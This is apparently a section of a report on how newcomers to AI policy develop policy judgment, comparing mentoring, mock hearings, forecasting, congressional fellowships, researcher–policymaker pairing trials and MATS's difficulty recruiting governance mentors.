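A marked-up memo shows how far a draft is from what the mentor would have written. The corrections to length, structure and fit with a particular committee's habits are probably sound, because the mentor has had plenty of feedback from readers on these. But the comments on whether the policy would work are just one person's opinion. Kahneman and Klein note that researchers often identify experts by asking their colleagues, which is reasonable if the colleagues are responding to something objective, such as how far a fire spread. Colleagues judging a memo often have no comparable outcome to go on.

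Mentors are probably inconsistent as well. In a 1970 study, 29 clinicians diagnosed patients from personality tests. A simple statistical model of how each clinician used the test results was almost always more accurate than the clinician, because it applied the same rule every time. A harsh mark-up may therefore reflect the mentor's mood that day more than the quality of the fellow's draft.

The bigger danger is that the fellow starts writing to avoid comments. After six months the mentor has few comments left to make, and both people think the fellow's policy judgment has improved, when the fellow has mostly learned to imitate the mentor. An easy way to check is to have someone who doesn't know the mentor's opinion read the drafts too. The mentor can also label each comment as a factual correction, a political prediction or a personal preference, so that the fellow knows which ones to argue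 with.

In a mock hearing, colleagues play the committee and question the fellow about a proposal. This tests whether the fellow knows the material and can answer a hostile question briefly. Simulation can make learning kinder by giving people clearer feedback. Hogarth and colleagues describe experiments in which people watched a series of simulated results from a chance process, then judged probabilities quite accurately on problems that people usually get wrong. Those simulations used the true probabilities, but a mock hearing relies on colleagues' guesses about what a senator would ask. If everyone in the room works for the same think tank, the fellow may learn to persuade people who already agree, especially the mentor. Taking questions from the transcript of a real hearing helps, as does asking an opponent of the proposal to play the chair.

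The mentor can't adjust the score of a written prediction. The mentor and fellow each write down a probability before seeing the other's, then compare Brier scores when the question resolves. This measures how well the fellow predicts events with clear answers. The scores mislead if the fellow picks easy questions or guesses what the mentor will say, so someone else should choose the questions. Good scores on predicting which bills will leave committee also don't show that the fellow can tell which bills would work.

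Fellows can now compare their forecasts with those of AI systems, which are hard to beat. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026) reports that several are statistically level with superforecasters, although the human forecasts in that comparison date from 2024. Professionals still had a slight lead in a tournament on the forecasting platform Metaculus (BenWilson, *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone*, 2026). A fellow who can't beat such a system on ordinary political questions should probably use it for those, and spend the mentor's time on causal questions, where nobody has shown that AI forecasts well.

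Reviewing a past decision lets a fellow study a whole case, including the result, in an afternoon. The review is meant to test whether the fellow can identify what mattered, but hindsight makes that look easy. Gardner and Tetlock observe that many pundits declare that whatever happened was inevitable and believe they saw it coming. A mentor who worked on the original decision has an extra reason to tell the story that way, and a fellow who wants to please will agree. Reviews also tend to cover proposals that passed, because people remember them. A fairer exercise includes proposals that failed and gives the fellow only the documents available at the time. The fellow then writes a recommendation before the mentor reveals what happened.

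In Klein's "premortem", a team considering a plan imagines that it has failed disastrously, and everyone spends two minutes writing down why. This gives people permission to voice doubts that organisations tend to suppress once they have committed to a plan. The exercise shows how many weaknesses the team can think of, but not how likely each one is. Klein has the leader read out the first reason, but if a nervous fellow is present, it may be better for the leader to go last.

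Readers such as committee staff or agency officials can react to a memo within days. Their reactions don't depend on the mentor's approval, and they show whether the memo reached someone who could use it. Getting it to such a person is an important part of policy judgment. But the fellow may start trying to please these readers instead of the mentor. Staff are often polite, and they like memos that support what their boss already wants.

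Readers may even keep asking for work they know is useless. During the Second World War, the economist Kenneth Arrow found that the army's month-long weather forecasts were worthless. His superiors replied that the commanding general knew this but needed the forecasts "for planning purposes". Fellows will therefore learn more by asking what a reader did differently after reading the memo than by asking whether it was helpful.

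Gardner and Tetlock also suggest that advocates on each side of a policy debate state in advance what they expect a policy to achieve and what would make them admit they were wrong. A fellow could add a paragraph to every memo answering both questions, and ask the mentor to write one separately. Most of the outcomes would become clear only after the fellowship had ended, so the programme would have to keep the paragraphs and return them to both people a few years later.

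## Interviews: analytical training compared with apprenticeship in a policy office

Much of what fellows learn in a placement doesn't produce a forecast or draft that can be graded, so researchers have to ask the people who were there. Interviews are good for learning how someone learned a job, but they can't show what the same person would have learned elsewhere. There seems to be no study that compares newcomers who spent a year in a policy office with similar people who spent it learning to do policy research.

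An apprentice learns by doing an office's daily work, for example on a placement. Analytical training teaches people to frame a question, weigh evidence and defend a recommendation, usually in a research fellowship or a degree.

### Inside congressional offices

Shorr (2018), in *TechCongress and Public Interest Technology*, interviewed ten TechCongress fellows and seven senior staff who had supervised them. Four of the supervisors worked for Democrats and three for Republicans.

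According to FedScoop's *Tech fellows provide value for members of Congress*, TechCongress commissioned the evaluation and the Ford Foundation, one of TechCongress's funders, paid for it. Shorr says the project didn't focus on "judging performance or probing for weakness", and put suggested changes to the programme in a separate, confidential report. Shorr promised not to connect names to comments, but an appendix lists all 17 people with their offices, so a colleague could probably guess who said what. Two of the fellows had also become permanent staff in their host offices. These circumstances would have encouraged people to be polite, so their complaints deserve more weight than their praise.

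Shorr asked the fellows which tools they had used to get things done. Seven had worked on letters from a member of Congress to an agency or company, and six had helped with hearings. Five mentioned meetings with visitors to the office, three mentioned roundtables and three mentioned internal memos. Only two had worked on bills and one on amendments. Fellows can learn to write letters fairly easily, but a bill often takes longer than a fellowship lasts. They disagreed about how much letters achieve. One said letters shame the recipient into acting, and another thought an office that really cared should legislate.

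Some committee offices met with lobbyists almost constantly. These meetings suited fellows particularly well, because a technologist could tell when a company's description of its own product was wrong. The meetings probably also taught the fellows a lot about how interest groups argue.

Fellows and supervisors agreed that newcomers could take on real responsibility within two months. One fellow noticed in the first month that an agency had not made legally required updates to its privacy protections. Another took over their closest colleague's job after two months, until the office found a replacement. A third was ready to take meetings alone after a couple of months. But Shorr interviewed five of the ten fellows in their third month, too early for them to say how the year would turn out. The examples are also better evidence that offices trusted the fellows than that the fellows' advice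 was good.

The fellow who took meetings alone said there had been "no deliberate teaching". Everyone was swamped, so the fellow took on small tasks for colleagues, at first creating more work than this saved. The fellow attributed 95% of the learning to just showing up and watching. In Health Policy Fellows' *Placement Office*, Eugene Rich, a health policy fellow in 2006–07, similarly recalls working around the clock under very able people who had hardly any time to supervise.

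Some fellows teach themselves, whatever the handbooks require of supervisors. It is hard to say how many, because Shorr asked supervisors what made a fellow useful and whether fellowships should be longer, but not what they had taught their fellows.

People who learn mainly by watching depend heavily on what they see, and some fellows worked in dysfunctional offices. One said that success meant "doing something cool that the boss gets credit for", which left colleagues competing with each other. Staff who compete have little reason to explain things to a newcomer. Fellows urged TechCongress to be much blunter about which offices to avoid.

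One of the fellows with the most policy experience credited their success to being an activist more than a technologist. This fellow thought that what mattered was thinking strategically and breaking a problem into small pieces, and that deep technical knowledge was mostly more than an office could use. Another fellow worried more about people who overestimate their technical knowledge, after clashing with two other fellows over an issue he knew well. Shorr concluded that every class should include one or two people with a policy background, partly because they mentor the rest.

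Supervisors disagreed about how much politics fellows should see. One said fellows often lack a "political filter": they judge a proposal on its merits and forget to ask whether voters at home will notice it. Another supervisor's office kept fellows away from politically charged subjects. That may protect fellows, but it also deprives them of much of the practice in predicting opposition that they need for policy judgment. Applicants should ask how an office handles this before they accept a placement.

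### What employers want from governance candidates

Shorr's fellows were technologists of all kinds. John Teichman's *AI Safety Talent Needs in 2026* deals more directly with AI. It draws on 23 interviews with hiring managers, research leads and funders in AI safety, which he conducted in the last quarter of 2025 for MATS Research, which runs the MATS fellowship.

Candidates for governance jobs mainly lacked knowledge of policy combined with direct experience of government. Many technically strong candidates didn't know which agencies exist, how Congress differs from the executive branch or what regulatory mechanisms are available. Teichman adds that much knowledge of political timing, bureaucracy and building relationships across party lines is tacit, so people can't get it from reading alone. Good candidates also had to work with people who disagreed with them, accept partial wins and put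 up with frustrating processes.

Teichman therefore recommends embedding people in real policy processes, for example in a congressional office, an agency or a think tank. He considers this far more valuable than policy projects done in isolation. MATS itself runs research projects, so it has no obvious interest in saying this.

Some of the gap can be closed without a placement, however. A newcomer can learn which agencies exist from a short course rather than a year in an office. *Preparing public health researchers to interact with state-level legislators*, an evaluation of a training course in Texas, gives some evidence that courses can cover more than basic facts. After the course, nearly 60 researchers rated their knowledge of how to support legislative offices about one point higher on a five-point scale. The researchers rated themselves, so they may have become more confident without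 becoming more useful to those offices.

The interviews are also weaker evidence about governance than the number 23 suggests. Most were about technical AI safety, and Teichman says the governance findings rest on a smaller sample but doesn't give its size. The results are a synthesis of impressions, with no count of how many people held each view. Employers also mainly see the candidates who apply to them.

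There is little else to check the findings against. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review from last spring, found surprisingly little recent public information about hiring in governance. Its list of useful skills resembles Teichman's, but the review draws on his interviews, so the similarity may not be independent support. Its fullest public source on governance hiring, a 2023 post by Sam Clarke, pointed instead to a need for researchers who could develop a research agenda. Newer, unpublished data pointed to a need for people who combine technical and policy knowledge, and for experienced political operators. Employers have therefore asked for both analysts and insiders.

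### The case for apprenticeship

One advantage of apprenticeship is speed. Kirshenbaum (2024), in *Exploring the Self-Perceived Role of Senior Legislative Staffers in Decision-Making*, recalls arriving in the US Senate with master's degrees in policy and science that hadn't prepared her for the job. Within a few months she knew the acronyms, the language and the culture. Khan describes the TechCongress fellowship as essentially "a master's in Congress".

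British fellows found the start much harder. The Economic and Social Research Council, a public research funder, appointed 25 academics to work with government departments between 2021 and 2023. Flinders and Benson-Egglenton (2025) interviewed 18 fellows and ten of their hosts for *Understanding the dynamics of research–policy fellowships*, and looked specifically for problems. Some fellows never fully understood how their department worked. One had three managers in the first few months, and the third was new to the team and didn't know its priorities well.

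These interviewers asked about barriers, which partly explains why the results look worse than Shorr's. The placements also differed. Many of the British fellows kept teaching at their universities, and one estimated that the two jobs added up to 120% or 125% of a full-time job. Many worked remotely, and a government department is much larger than a senator's office. The speed that Shorr described probably requires a full-time fellow who sits near a small team.

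Even in Congress, where people can be useful within two months, becoming good at the job takes much longer. In Siegel Family Endowment's *Building Dynamic and Diverse Tech Capacity in Congress* (2023), TechCongress's founder estimates that a technologist's output triples with each further year. At that rate, someone who stays four years produces 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 = 40 units of work, while four people who each stay one year produce 4 in total. The estimate is an impression, and the founder was using it to argue for turning fellows into permanent staff. If it is even roughly right, a typical placement ends just as the fellow is about to become much more productive.

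Apprentices also make contacts. According to Jones (2025), in *Supplying State Legislatures With Scientific Expertise*, the Eagleton fellowship in New Jersey has placed 11 scientists in legislative offices since 2019 and reported that host offices hired half of its alumni full-time. That is only about five people, but a year of working together tests a candidate more thoroughly than most hiring tests do. MATS Research found that employers across AI safety give more weight to having worked with a candidate, or to a strong endorsement from a colleague they trust, than to interviews or publications. A fellow leaves a placement with several people who can give that endorsement.

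Apprentices also learn what is practical. One fellow Shorr interviewed, a scientist who had never worked in policy, at first thought that congressional staff who talked all day were only pretending to work. The fellow later realised that they were collecting competing views before advising someone very powerful. A lecturer could have explained this quickly, but the fellow would probably not have believed it. Another fellow had worked out how to choose tasks by finding out what the member of Congress cared about, seeing where the fellow's own knowledge was relevant, and doing the part nobody else was doing.

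### The case for analytical training

Staff in a congressional office have very little time to work out new ideas. Shorr's fellows mostly wrote letters, prepared hearings and met visitors, all in response to issues already on the agenda. CSET could begin work on chip export controls in 2019 because its researchers didn't have to prepare a lawmaker for the next day's votes. If every newcomer followed the MATS advice and joined an office, the field would have more people who could carry out a policy but fewer who could design one.

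Researchers are also freer to question an office's assumptions. Kirshenbaum interviewed 26 current and former senior congressional staff in 2022, 15 from Democratic offices and 11 from Republican ones. On scientific issues such as climate change, they usually looked first to their party's position and then often sought evidence to support it. Some felt pressure to defend a position they knew was scientifically wrong. The staff also valued industry lobbyists above academic scientists as a source of information, partly because lobbyists knew the history of an issue.

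People who had worked there for less than three years were the most likely to use government agencies, the internet and Congress's research service. Those who had stayed longest relied mainly on colleagues, committee staff and lobbyists. Time in the office may have changed whom they trusted, which is a risk for anyone training there. But Kirshenbaum compared different people instead of following the same people over time, and many longer-serving staff may simply have known whom to call. Kirshenbaum also found some of the interviewees through personal contacts, so they may not be typical.

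*Legislative Staff and Representation in Congress* (Hertel-Fernandez, Mildenberger and Stokes, 2018) found that senior staff also systematically misjudged their constituents' opinions. The study surveyed chiefs of staff and legislative directors in 91 offices about support for five policy proposals, according to Columbia Magazine's *How Congress Misreads Public Opinion*. A fellow who asks a legislative director whether voters will accept a measure may therefore get a confident wrong answer and repeat it for years, while someone with analytical training is more likely to look for a poll.

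Research organisations have their own assumptions. Kirshenbaum's interviewees complained that academics look at a problem through one lens and don't understand how Congress works. A newcomer taught only by researchers may never hear this objection from someone whose support a proposal needs.

Analytical skills should also survive a change of government better than knowledge of who matters in the current one. If control of Congress changes in January, new people will chair the committees, and a fellow's knowledge of what the old chairs would accept will lose much of its value. Flinders and Benson-Egglenton found that staff turnover, even without an election, forced some fellows to explain their role repeatedly. One host admitted that a department could be full of people who work well with academics and lose many of them within two years.

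This argument is easy to overstate, though. Knowledge of how a bill moves through committee stays useful when the chair changes, while a detailed analysis of AI models can be out of date within months. The methods behind the analysis, such as checking the evidence for a claim, stay useful longer. Scientists seem able to use these methods in government. An Australian scientist who spent a fellowship year in the health department reports in *From Bench to Bureaucracy* that strategic thinking and the ability to synthesise evidence proved useful there, after an initial period of learning acronyms and writing styles.

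### Combining the two

A placement, even in a famous department, may be a research job rather than an apprenticeship in policymaking. British government analysts and policy officials tend to work separately, and one fellow took a while to realise that they had joined the analysts. Another bypassed the analysts to talk to policy teams directly, which annoyed the host. A fellow who wants to learn policy judgment should therefore ask which team they will join.

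Most mixed programmes begin with a course. TechCongress spends part of its three-week orientation on case studies, in which former fellows explain legislation they worked on. According to Genes to Genomes, California's science fellows get a month of full-time training in reading bills, analysing issues and meeting lawmakers, with daily homework. They practise in mock hearings before joining the legislature, then meet every Friday for briefings and career development. The Friday meetings may be the best feature, because fellows can bring problems they couldn't have understood during the first month.

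The British scheme's first training session did not take place until July 2022, when most fellows were already three or four months into their placements. It covered how government institutions work, mainly from an outsider's point of view, but by then the fellows wanted help with unwritten rules and office relationships. Several would have preferred less training and more time with each other, and one called the fellows' monthly online coffee meetings "a bit of a lifesaver".

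Some people do the apprenticeship before the analytical training. In spring 2026, Georgetown University's McCourt School of Public Policy ran its *Congressional Technology & Policy Fellowship* for people who already worked in Congress. They met for two and a half hours on Fridays from 20 March to 1 May, or 17.5 hours in total if they met every week. The school says the course covered how legislators can make sure agencies are able to carry out a law. Staff who have watched a bill pass are well placed to learn this, since their office often moves on to other work before anyone sees the result.

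The best order probably depends on what the newcomer already knows. An AI engineer who can analyse a technical proposal but has never worked in government needs a short course on institutions and then a placement. A former campaign worker may need the research fellowship more. A good argument for starting someone new to both with research is that they can form some views of their own before absorbing those of an office. The argument for starting them in an office is that they would choose more useful research questions after seeing what officials struggle with. GovAI's applied track offers a little of both, since a fellow can work on a partner's real problem without joining a government office.

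Doing both can also limit what a researcher publishes. Many of the British fellows couldn't publish what they had worked on, partly because their hosts worried about confidentiality, and one returned to academia after 18 months with no publications. Universities may count that as a career gap. Anyone who plans to go back to research should settle, before the placement starts, what they can publish.

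Organisers have to make most of these choices with little evidence. In *Training researchers to engage in policy in the United States*, Akerlof, Schenk and colleagues (2025) counted 174 American programmes that prepare researchers for policy, including placements, degrees and student groups, but found that few studies had tested such training. They also spoke to the leaders of 12 programmes in Virginia, who saw limited scope to use evidence-based methods in their own teaching. In 2021 Moore suggested that Congress's research service develop a standard course on procedure and legislative skills for all incoming fellows. Fellows would then start their placements with the same basic training, which would make the placements easier to compare.

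### AI and the work of junior staff

The employers and funders MATS Research interviewed expected AI to raise the standard for junior staff, though they were talking mainly about engineers. Experienced engineers notice and fix badly designed AI code, while junior ones often accept it and build something that colleagues later have to rewrite. Employers expected that within two to five years they would need fewer junior people for technical execution and would place more value on research taste, strategic judgement and skill with people.

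The same thing could easily happen in policy. Letters were the most common tool among Shorr's fellows and among the easiest to learn, but AI can now draft one in seconds. A busy legislative director has less reason to assign a letter to a newcomer and then spend an hour correcting it. This saves the office time, but the newcomer loses practice that would have helped them judge AI drafts.

Writing samples may also reveal less about applicants. Khan says TechCongress doesn't discourage applicants from using AI, which can help especially with the policy memo, but warns that everyone has access to the same models. A fellow can regain some of the practice by writing a recommendation before consulting a model, then explaining to the supervisor which of the model's changes they accepted and why.

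Supervision is harder to replace. Teichman found that organisations without enough senior people to train juniors hire those who need little help, so newcomers have to get their early practice elsewhere. If host offices start to select the same way, programmes will have to let fellows make their first mistakes before the placement begins. California's month of homework and mock hearings gives fellows more chance to do that than a few days of lectures.

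## Trials and case studies: pairing researchers with policy practitioners

A busy office has to do much less for a pairing than for a placement. The researcher and practitioner meet occasionally, and each can ask about things nobody has written down. The researcher should learn which questions officials need answered, and by when. The practitioner should learn how much the evidence can support, for instance that tests of one chatbot can't justify a rule for all chatbots.

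Researchers often struggle to get contact with policy practitioners. *FareShare* (2025), a paper about a tool for workers whose accounts an algorithm has shut down, refers to long-standing difficulties in getting policymakers to take part and to a mismatch between the methods researchers use and the evidence policymakers need. *Improving the influence of evidence in policy creation* (Guillot-Wright and Oliver, 2022) cites a count of more than 400 organisations that work on connecting research with policy, but only a few of these efforts have been evaluated. The best evidence comes from a randomised trial in the US Congress.

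### A randomised trial in Congress

The Research-to-Policy Collaboration, which began in 2015, introduces researchers to congressional offices. *Lawmakers Use of Scientific Evidence Can Be Improved* (Crowley, Scott and colleagues, 2021) reports a 2019 trial of the programme on child and family policy. The trial randomly assigned 96 offices and 226 researchers, each to either the programme or a control condition. Control offices received publicly available research materials, and control researchers received conventional training materials on working with policymakers.

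In the programme, a policy associate (a staff member who knows how Congress works) first asked each office about its goals for the session. The programme then found researchers with relevant expertise and trained them. Before arranging any meetings, the associate went back to each office to ask what it needed in the near future. Programme staff matched researchers with offices by subject and availability, and considered whether a researcher had worked in the lawmaker's state. At the meeting, the researchers and congressional staff discussed what the research implied for the office's plans. Immediately afterwards, they agreed on next steps, a timeline and who would follow up. The researchers might then summarise studies, help with a briefing, testify or comment on the wording of a bill.

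This order is probably the programme's best feature, because a researcher who begins by presenting a recent paper may find out only at the end of the meeting that the office is working on something else.

Crowley and colleagues asked congressional staff how much they valued research for three purposes: understanding an issue, making a specific decision, and arguing for or against an existing proposal. Staff in the programme's offices valued research for understanding issues 7% more than staff in control offices did. If the control offices averaged 4 on the five-point scale, that would be a difference of about 0.3 points. There was no significant difference for the other two purposes.

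The programme's offices were also more likely than the control offices to introduce bills that contained language about research. In the six months after the programme began, offices in the trial introduced 405 bills on children and families, and 108 of them contained such language. Crowley and colleagues report that "23.30% more" of the programme's offices than of the control offices introduced at least one of these 108 bills, but it is unclear whether they mean a relative difference or percentage points. Their other percentages imply that they analysed 92 offices, 60 of which introduced at least one. If the two groups were the same size, a relative difference would mean about 33 offices against 27, and a difference in percentage points about 35 against 25. *To Support Evidence-Based Policymaking, Bring Researchers and Policymakers Together*, a later article by Crowley and Scott in Issues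 in Science and Technology, describes the result as statistically significant, which fits the larger gap better.

Offices in the programme were no more likely than the others to introduce a child and family bill. One would expect this if the researchers helped with work the offices had already planned and didn't push new bills.

However, the bill measure is crude, because it counted calls for more research as well as references to studies and statistical results, and it didn't capture whether a bill used the evidence correctly. Researchers could suggest wording for a bill, so some of the extra language may have been their own. That would also explain how the bills could change without staff placing more value on research for specific decisions. Crowley and Scott point out that federal behavioural health bills that cited evidence were over three times more likely to become law, but lawmakers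 who cite evidence may also be better at getting bills passed.

The people who developed the programme for Congress also ran the trial. Bill texts are public, so the bill results are less exposed to bias than the survey, whose respondents knew whether they had been meeting researchers. The offices had agreed to take part, and offices with no interest in research might have reacted differently.

Researchers in the programme reported knowing more about the rules on lobbying and became more convinced that talking to policymakers improved their own research. Their contact with policymakers stayed about the same while the control group's fell, so the programme seems to have prevented a decline more than it produced an increase. The control group's reported knowledge of lobbying rules also fell, which is odd over about six months. Perhaps people who had volunteered to meet congressional staff lost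 interest when they got only training materials. Crowley and colleagues didn't check whether anyone chose better research questions afterwards, though choosing better questions is much of what a pairing should teach a researcher.

The programme took little of the researchers' time. *Shifting the paradigm of research-to-policy impact* (Scott, Crowley and colleagues, 2024) reports that most participants in an earlier pilot with ten offices spent about six hours on it. A full-time placement teaches much more, but few researchers can leave their jobs for a year.

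### A week in Westminster

The Royal Society's scheme is older and simpler. It gets about 250 applications a year for 30 places, according to *From lab to lawmaking* (2023), an article from the marine research laboratory PML. The matching seems to depend partly on geography. For example, the Royal Society paired Matthew Hannon, who studied technology and innovation at the University of Strathclyde in Glasgow, with the Glasgow MP Alison Thewliss. In 2026 the scientists' hosts included Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons committee on science and technology.

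The pairs first meet during a week in Westminster. An older description, Bournemouth University's *The Royal Society*, lists workshops, invited speakers and two days of shadowing. The 2025 programme lasted four days, according to the Royal Society's *Trading places* (2025). Government Science and Engineering's *Bringing Science and Policy Together* (2026) reports that the civil service's science and engineering profession hosted the whole group for an afternoon in 2026. A scientist may therefore spend only about two days with their partner before going home.

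The politicians' return visit is the part most likely to teach them which conclusions evidence can support, because they can see how a research team collects its data and ask which questions the results don't answer. But the visit takes place months after the first meeting and depends on a politician finding a free day.

The title of Alex Smith's 2012 blog post about the scheme, *The scientist as political tourist*, describes the obvious risk well. A scientist can see in two days that a committee chair has no time to read a journal article, but needs longer to learn when to send the chair a one-page summary.

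The scheme is meant to build lasting relationships, but after 25 years the public evidence for them consists mainly of participants' accounts. The Royal Society's *Past Pairing Scheme cohorts* links to many of these, including one from Loughborough University on AI adoption. People who enjoyed the week are more likely to write about it, and universities like to publicise their scientists' visits to Parliament. The society could easily run a better evaluation. The scheme turns away about 220 applicants a year, so the society could shortlist 60 good applicants, choose 30 at random to take part, and ask all 60 two years later how often they talk to policymakers.

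### Relationships or translation

Oduro, Marwick and colleagues (2025), in *Troubling translation*, use two case studies to argue that getting sociotechnical research into AI governance takes meaningful relationships. Such research studies an AI system together with the people and institutions that use it. Many researchers hope to influence policy without meeting anyone, by rewriting their findings in plain language. Oduro, Marwick and colleagues argue that this kind of translation isn't enough, and that calls for it overlook how complicated policymaking is.

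Suppose researchers find that software for ranking job applicants does little harm when recruiters treat the ranking as one opinion among several, but a lot when they interview only the top ten. If the researchers write a one-page summary saying that the software is biased, a lawmaker might respond by requiring a bias test that the software passes. In a conversation, the lawmaker could ask why the harm varies and learn that the rule should cover how recruiters use the ranking. This sort of simplification seems common. *Regulating AI* (2026) compares reports by US state legislative committees with academic work on how people use computers, and concludes that the committees emphasise isolated risks while the researchers stress the social setting.

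Oduro and colleagues' argument is plausible, but case studies can't show whether a well-written brief would have worked as well. The trial in Congress comes closer to testing this, since the control offices received research materials without the meetings. The offices that had meetings did better, but they also got a needs assessment and follow-up help from the programme's staff, so it isn't certain that the relationships made the difference.

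Sending people research can also have some effect by itself. In *SciComm Optimizer for Policy Engagement*, Scott, Collier and colleagues (2023) report a randomised trial of this with state legislators. Those who received the research messages referred to research in over 20% more of their social media posts than the control group did. However, writing a post takes much less effort than writing a bill, and legislators may cite a study in public without changing their minds.

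AI has made plain-language summaries less valuable because, as Bommasani (2025) points out in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, language models can produce them on demand. Bommasani still sees value in policy briefs that fit the evidence to a particular decision. To write one, a researcher has to know what the decision is and who will make it, and often the only way to find out is to ask someone in the relevant policy office.

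### Pairing in AI policy

In 2024, technical researchers were calling for closer work with policymakers. *Position* (Reuel, Soder and colleagues, 2024) compared policy documents from the European Union, the United States and China with the technical methods then available. It found that many of the rules depended on methods that were immature or didn't exist. For instance, the EU's AI Act asked developers to pay attention to possible biases in their data, but researchers had no generally accepted technical definition of fairness. The EU and the US both wanted developers to report the training of very large models, but governments had no way to verify whether someone was training one. Both also required tests for dangerous behaviour, but no such tests existed for many risks.

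These examples show what each side of a pairing could learn. An official who talked to a researcher might avoid writing a rule that nobody could enforce, and the researcher would find out which missing method a government needed most. Some of the details are out of date, because President Trump revoked the main US order in January 2025 and testing methods have changed a great deal since 2024. Reuel and colleagues also wrote a position paper, so they argued for closer collaboration without testing whether it would help.

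The trial in Congress is the strongest reason to think pairing would work for AI policy, but some of its results transfer to AI better than others. The procedure should transfer well, because asking an office what it needs before choosing a researcher makes sense on any subject. Crowley and colleagues repeated the approach on a smaller scale with about 20 state legislators in Texas, and a later project there adapted it to public health and a different legislative calendar. These projects suggest that the approach can work outside Congress and outside child and family policy, but not that the effect would be the same size.

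AI policy is also harder in some ways. Researchers have studied child maltreatment for decades and can often tell an office which interventions work, but a finding about AI models may be out of date by the time a bill gets a hearing. AI companies hold much of the best information about their models and employ many of the people who understand them. A programme that recruits those people brings in experts whose employers have a stake in the bill, but if it excludes them, the office may hear only from people who are guessing about how the newest models work.

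The trial's main measure would work badly for AI too. Bills on AI often call for studies and evaluations, so counting research language would be weak evidence of whether the sponsor had learned anything. A better trial would have independent engineers judge whether developers and regulators could carry out each bill's requirements with existing methods. The engineers would not know which offices had been talking to researchers. This would directly test whether pairing closes the gap that Reuel and colleagues described.

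The Public Technology Leadership Collaborative, a network run by the research institute Data & Society, connects AI researchers with officials. Its more than 500 members include scholars and leaders from federal, state and local government. It works with state attorneys general, governors' offices, agencies and legislators, and offers what it calls "expert matchmaking". This is looser than the Royal Society's scheme. An official with questions about facial recognition and benefits software might talk to a different expert about each, which gives better answers but less time to build trust with either expert.

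The evidence that it works is thin. Erie Meyer, a former chief technologist at the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, says on the network's website that it gives access to top researchers on a scale Meyer had never had in more than ten years in government and technology regulation. But Meyer sits on the network's steering committee and co-wrote *Troubling translation* with three people who work at Data & Society. *Troubling translation* may well be right about relationships, but people with no connection to the network need to check.

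AI researchers disagree with one another, so an official with one trusted contact may mistake that person's opinion for the view of the field. Bommasani suggests that NeurIPS, the largest AI conference, should organise a process for finding out what AI researchers agree on, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does for climate science. The climate panel publishes a full report about every five years, which is too slow for a bill that moves in a few months. A faster process would help pairs by letting the official check a contact's advice against its findings.

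### How pairings fail

A pairing can easily turn into a free research service. In the congressional pilot, ten offices made 79 requests for things like briefs, speakers and policy analysis, and the researchers did the work as volunteers. Scott and colleagues note in their 2024 paper that universities give little credit for this work and that it competes with teaching and publishing. The researcher should ask for something in return. For instance, a staff member could read a research plan before the study starts, or explain afterwards which part of a brief the lawmaker used. With a political tourist the problem is reversed, because the official gives up two days and gets nothing useful in return. It would help if each partner arrived with one question that the other was well placed to answer.

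Timetables are a more practical problem. A staff member may need an answer by the afternoon, while a researcher may take a year to finish a study and can't cancel a lecture. According to Guillot-Wright and Oliver, arranging the meetings in Congress was among the more tedious parts of the programme's work, and the programme fitted them around the policymakers' schedules. It also offered six online training sessions, which covered role play and how to avoid lobbying. At first researchers had to attend these before they could meet an office, but the programme dropped the requirement because of scheduling conflicts. That probably kept some researchers in the programme, but it also let people meet congressional staff without having practised.

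A network handles scheduling conflicts better than a single pair, because someone else can answer when one researcher is busy. A pair can also prepare in quiet months. *Interactive AI and Human Behavior* (2025) recommends building long-term relationships with policymakers early, so that they are in place when new concerns arise. When a representative wanted to add language on model containment to the FRONTIER Act last August, a researcher who had already discussed the subject with the office could have helped within days.

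Contact can also turn a researcher into an advocate. Scott and colleagues want researchers to act as "honest brokers", who explain the options impartially rather than campaign for one. The congressional programme trained its researchers not to lobby, and its offices didn't come to value research more as political ammunition. That result is mildly reassuring, but it doesn't show whether the researchers stayed neutral.

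Neutrality is difficult to maintain once an office trusts a researcher, because staff will eventually ask what the researcher would do. Refusing to answer isn't ideal, since lobbyists will readily give their own view. The researcher can set out the options and the evidence for each, then give a personal view separately and say who funds the research. Organisers should be just as open. Data & Society says that its network wants technology policy guided by justice, equity and accountability. Many officials share those values, but they should know that the network isn't a neutral broker in Scott and colleagues' sense.

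Finally, the practitioner may change jobs. Crowley and colleagues' second survey of offices came about six months after the first, too soon to learn whether the relationships outlasted the staff who had formed them. Their programme recruits offices, so a policy associate can introduce the researcher to whoever takes over. An informal pair has nobody to do this. Data & Society intended its network to last beyond the term of any official or administration, and in Meyer's case this has partly worked. Meyer has left the consumer bureau for a university but remains in the network, so other members can still draw on Meyer's experience. However, the bureau no longer has Meyer on its staff to call them. Researchers can protect themselves a little by asking early to meet a second person in the office, preferably one whose job doesn't depend on the next election.

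## Programme figures: applicants, mentors and alumni careers

A pairing may take only a few hours of an official's time, but a fellow needs an experienced person's time almost every week for about three months. Programmes publish some figures on how many people they teach, how many they turn away and where their fellows work afterwards. The headcounts are fairly reliable, but the success rates are harder to interpret because each programme defines success itself and seldom reports what happened to the applicants it rejected.

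### When MATS couldn't find governance mentors

In 2024 Ryan Kidd, who helps to run MATS, described its efforts to recruit governance mentors. MATS approached seven people for summer 2023, and one was interested. It tried again for the following winter with little success. It then approached 25 people about its next two programmes and asked them to tell their colleagues. Seven more people expressed interest, and MATS supported four governance mentors in summer 2024.

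Kidd said that funding wasn't limiting MATS's plans that summer and that MATS would expand its governance work if more good mentors came forward. This is fairly strong evidence that mentors were scarce. But Kidd had a reason to stress the obstacles, having been criticised by someone who thought MATS should do more on governance.

Kidd thought other programmes, including GovAI, IAPS and Horizon, were already using most of the available people. This is plausible for 2024 but explains summer 2023 less well. In May 2023, at least three organisations that might have run summer research programmes had none planned, so some of their researchers were presumably free.

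Kidd also suspected that some people avoided MATS because of its association with AI alignment and with the communities around it in Berkeley. If that was the main reason, the same people might have mentored elsewhere, and MATS had a recruitment problem that the wider field didn't share. Kidd didn't report why the people who declined said no, so both explanations are informed guesses.

Some independent evidence points to a wider shortage. Sam Clarke interviewed a small number of employers in 2023 for *Some talent needs in AI governance* and found that all of them wanted people who could develop concrete policy proposals, but that very few people could. Those few are also the obvious mentors for anyone learning the same work, so programmes were competing with employers for their time.

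### Places and mentors in late 2026

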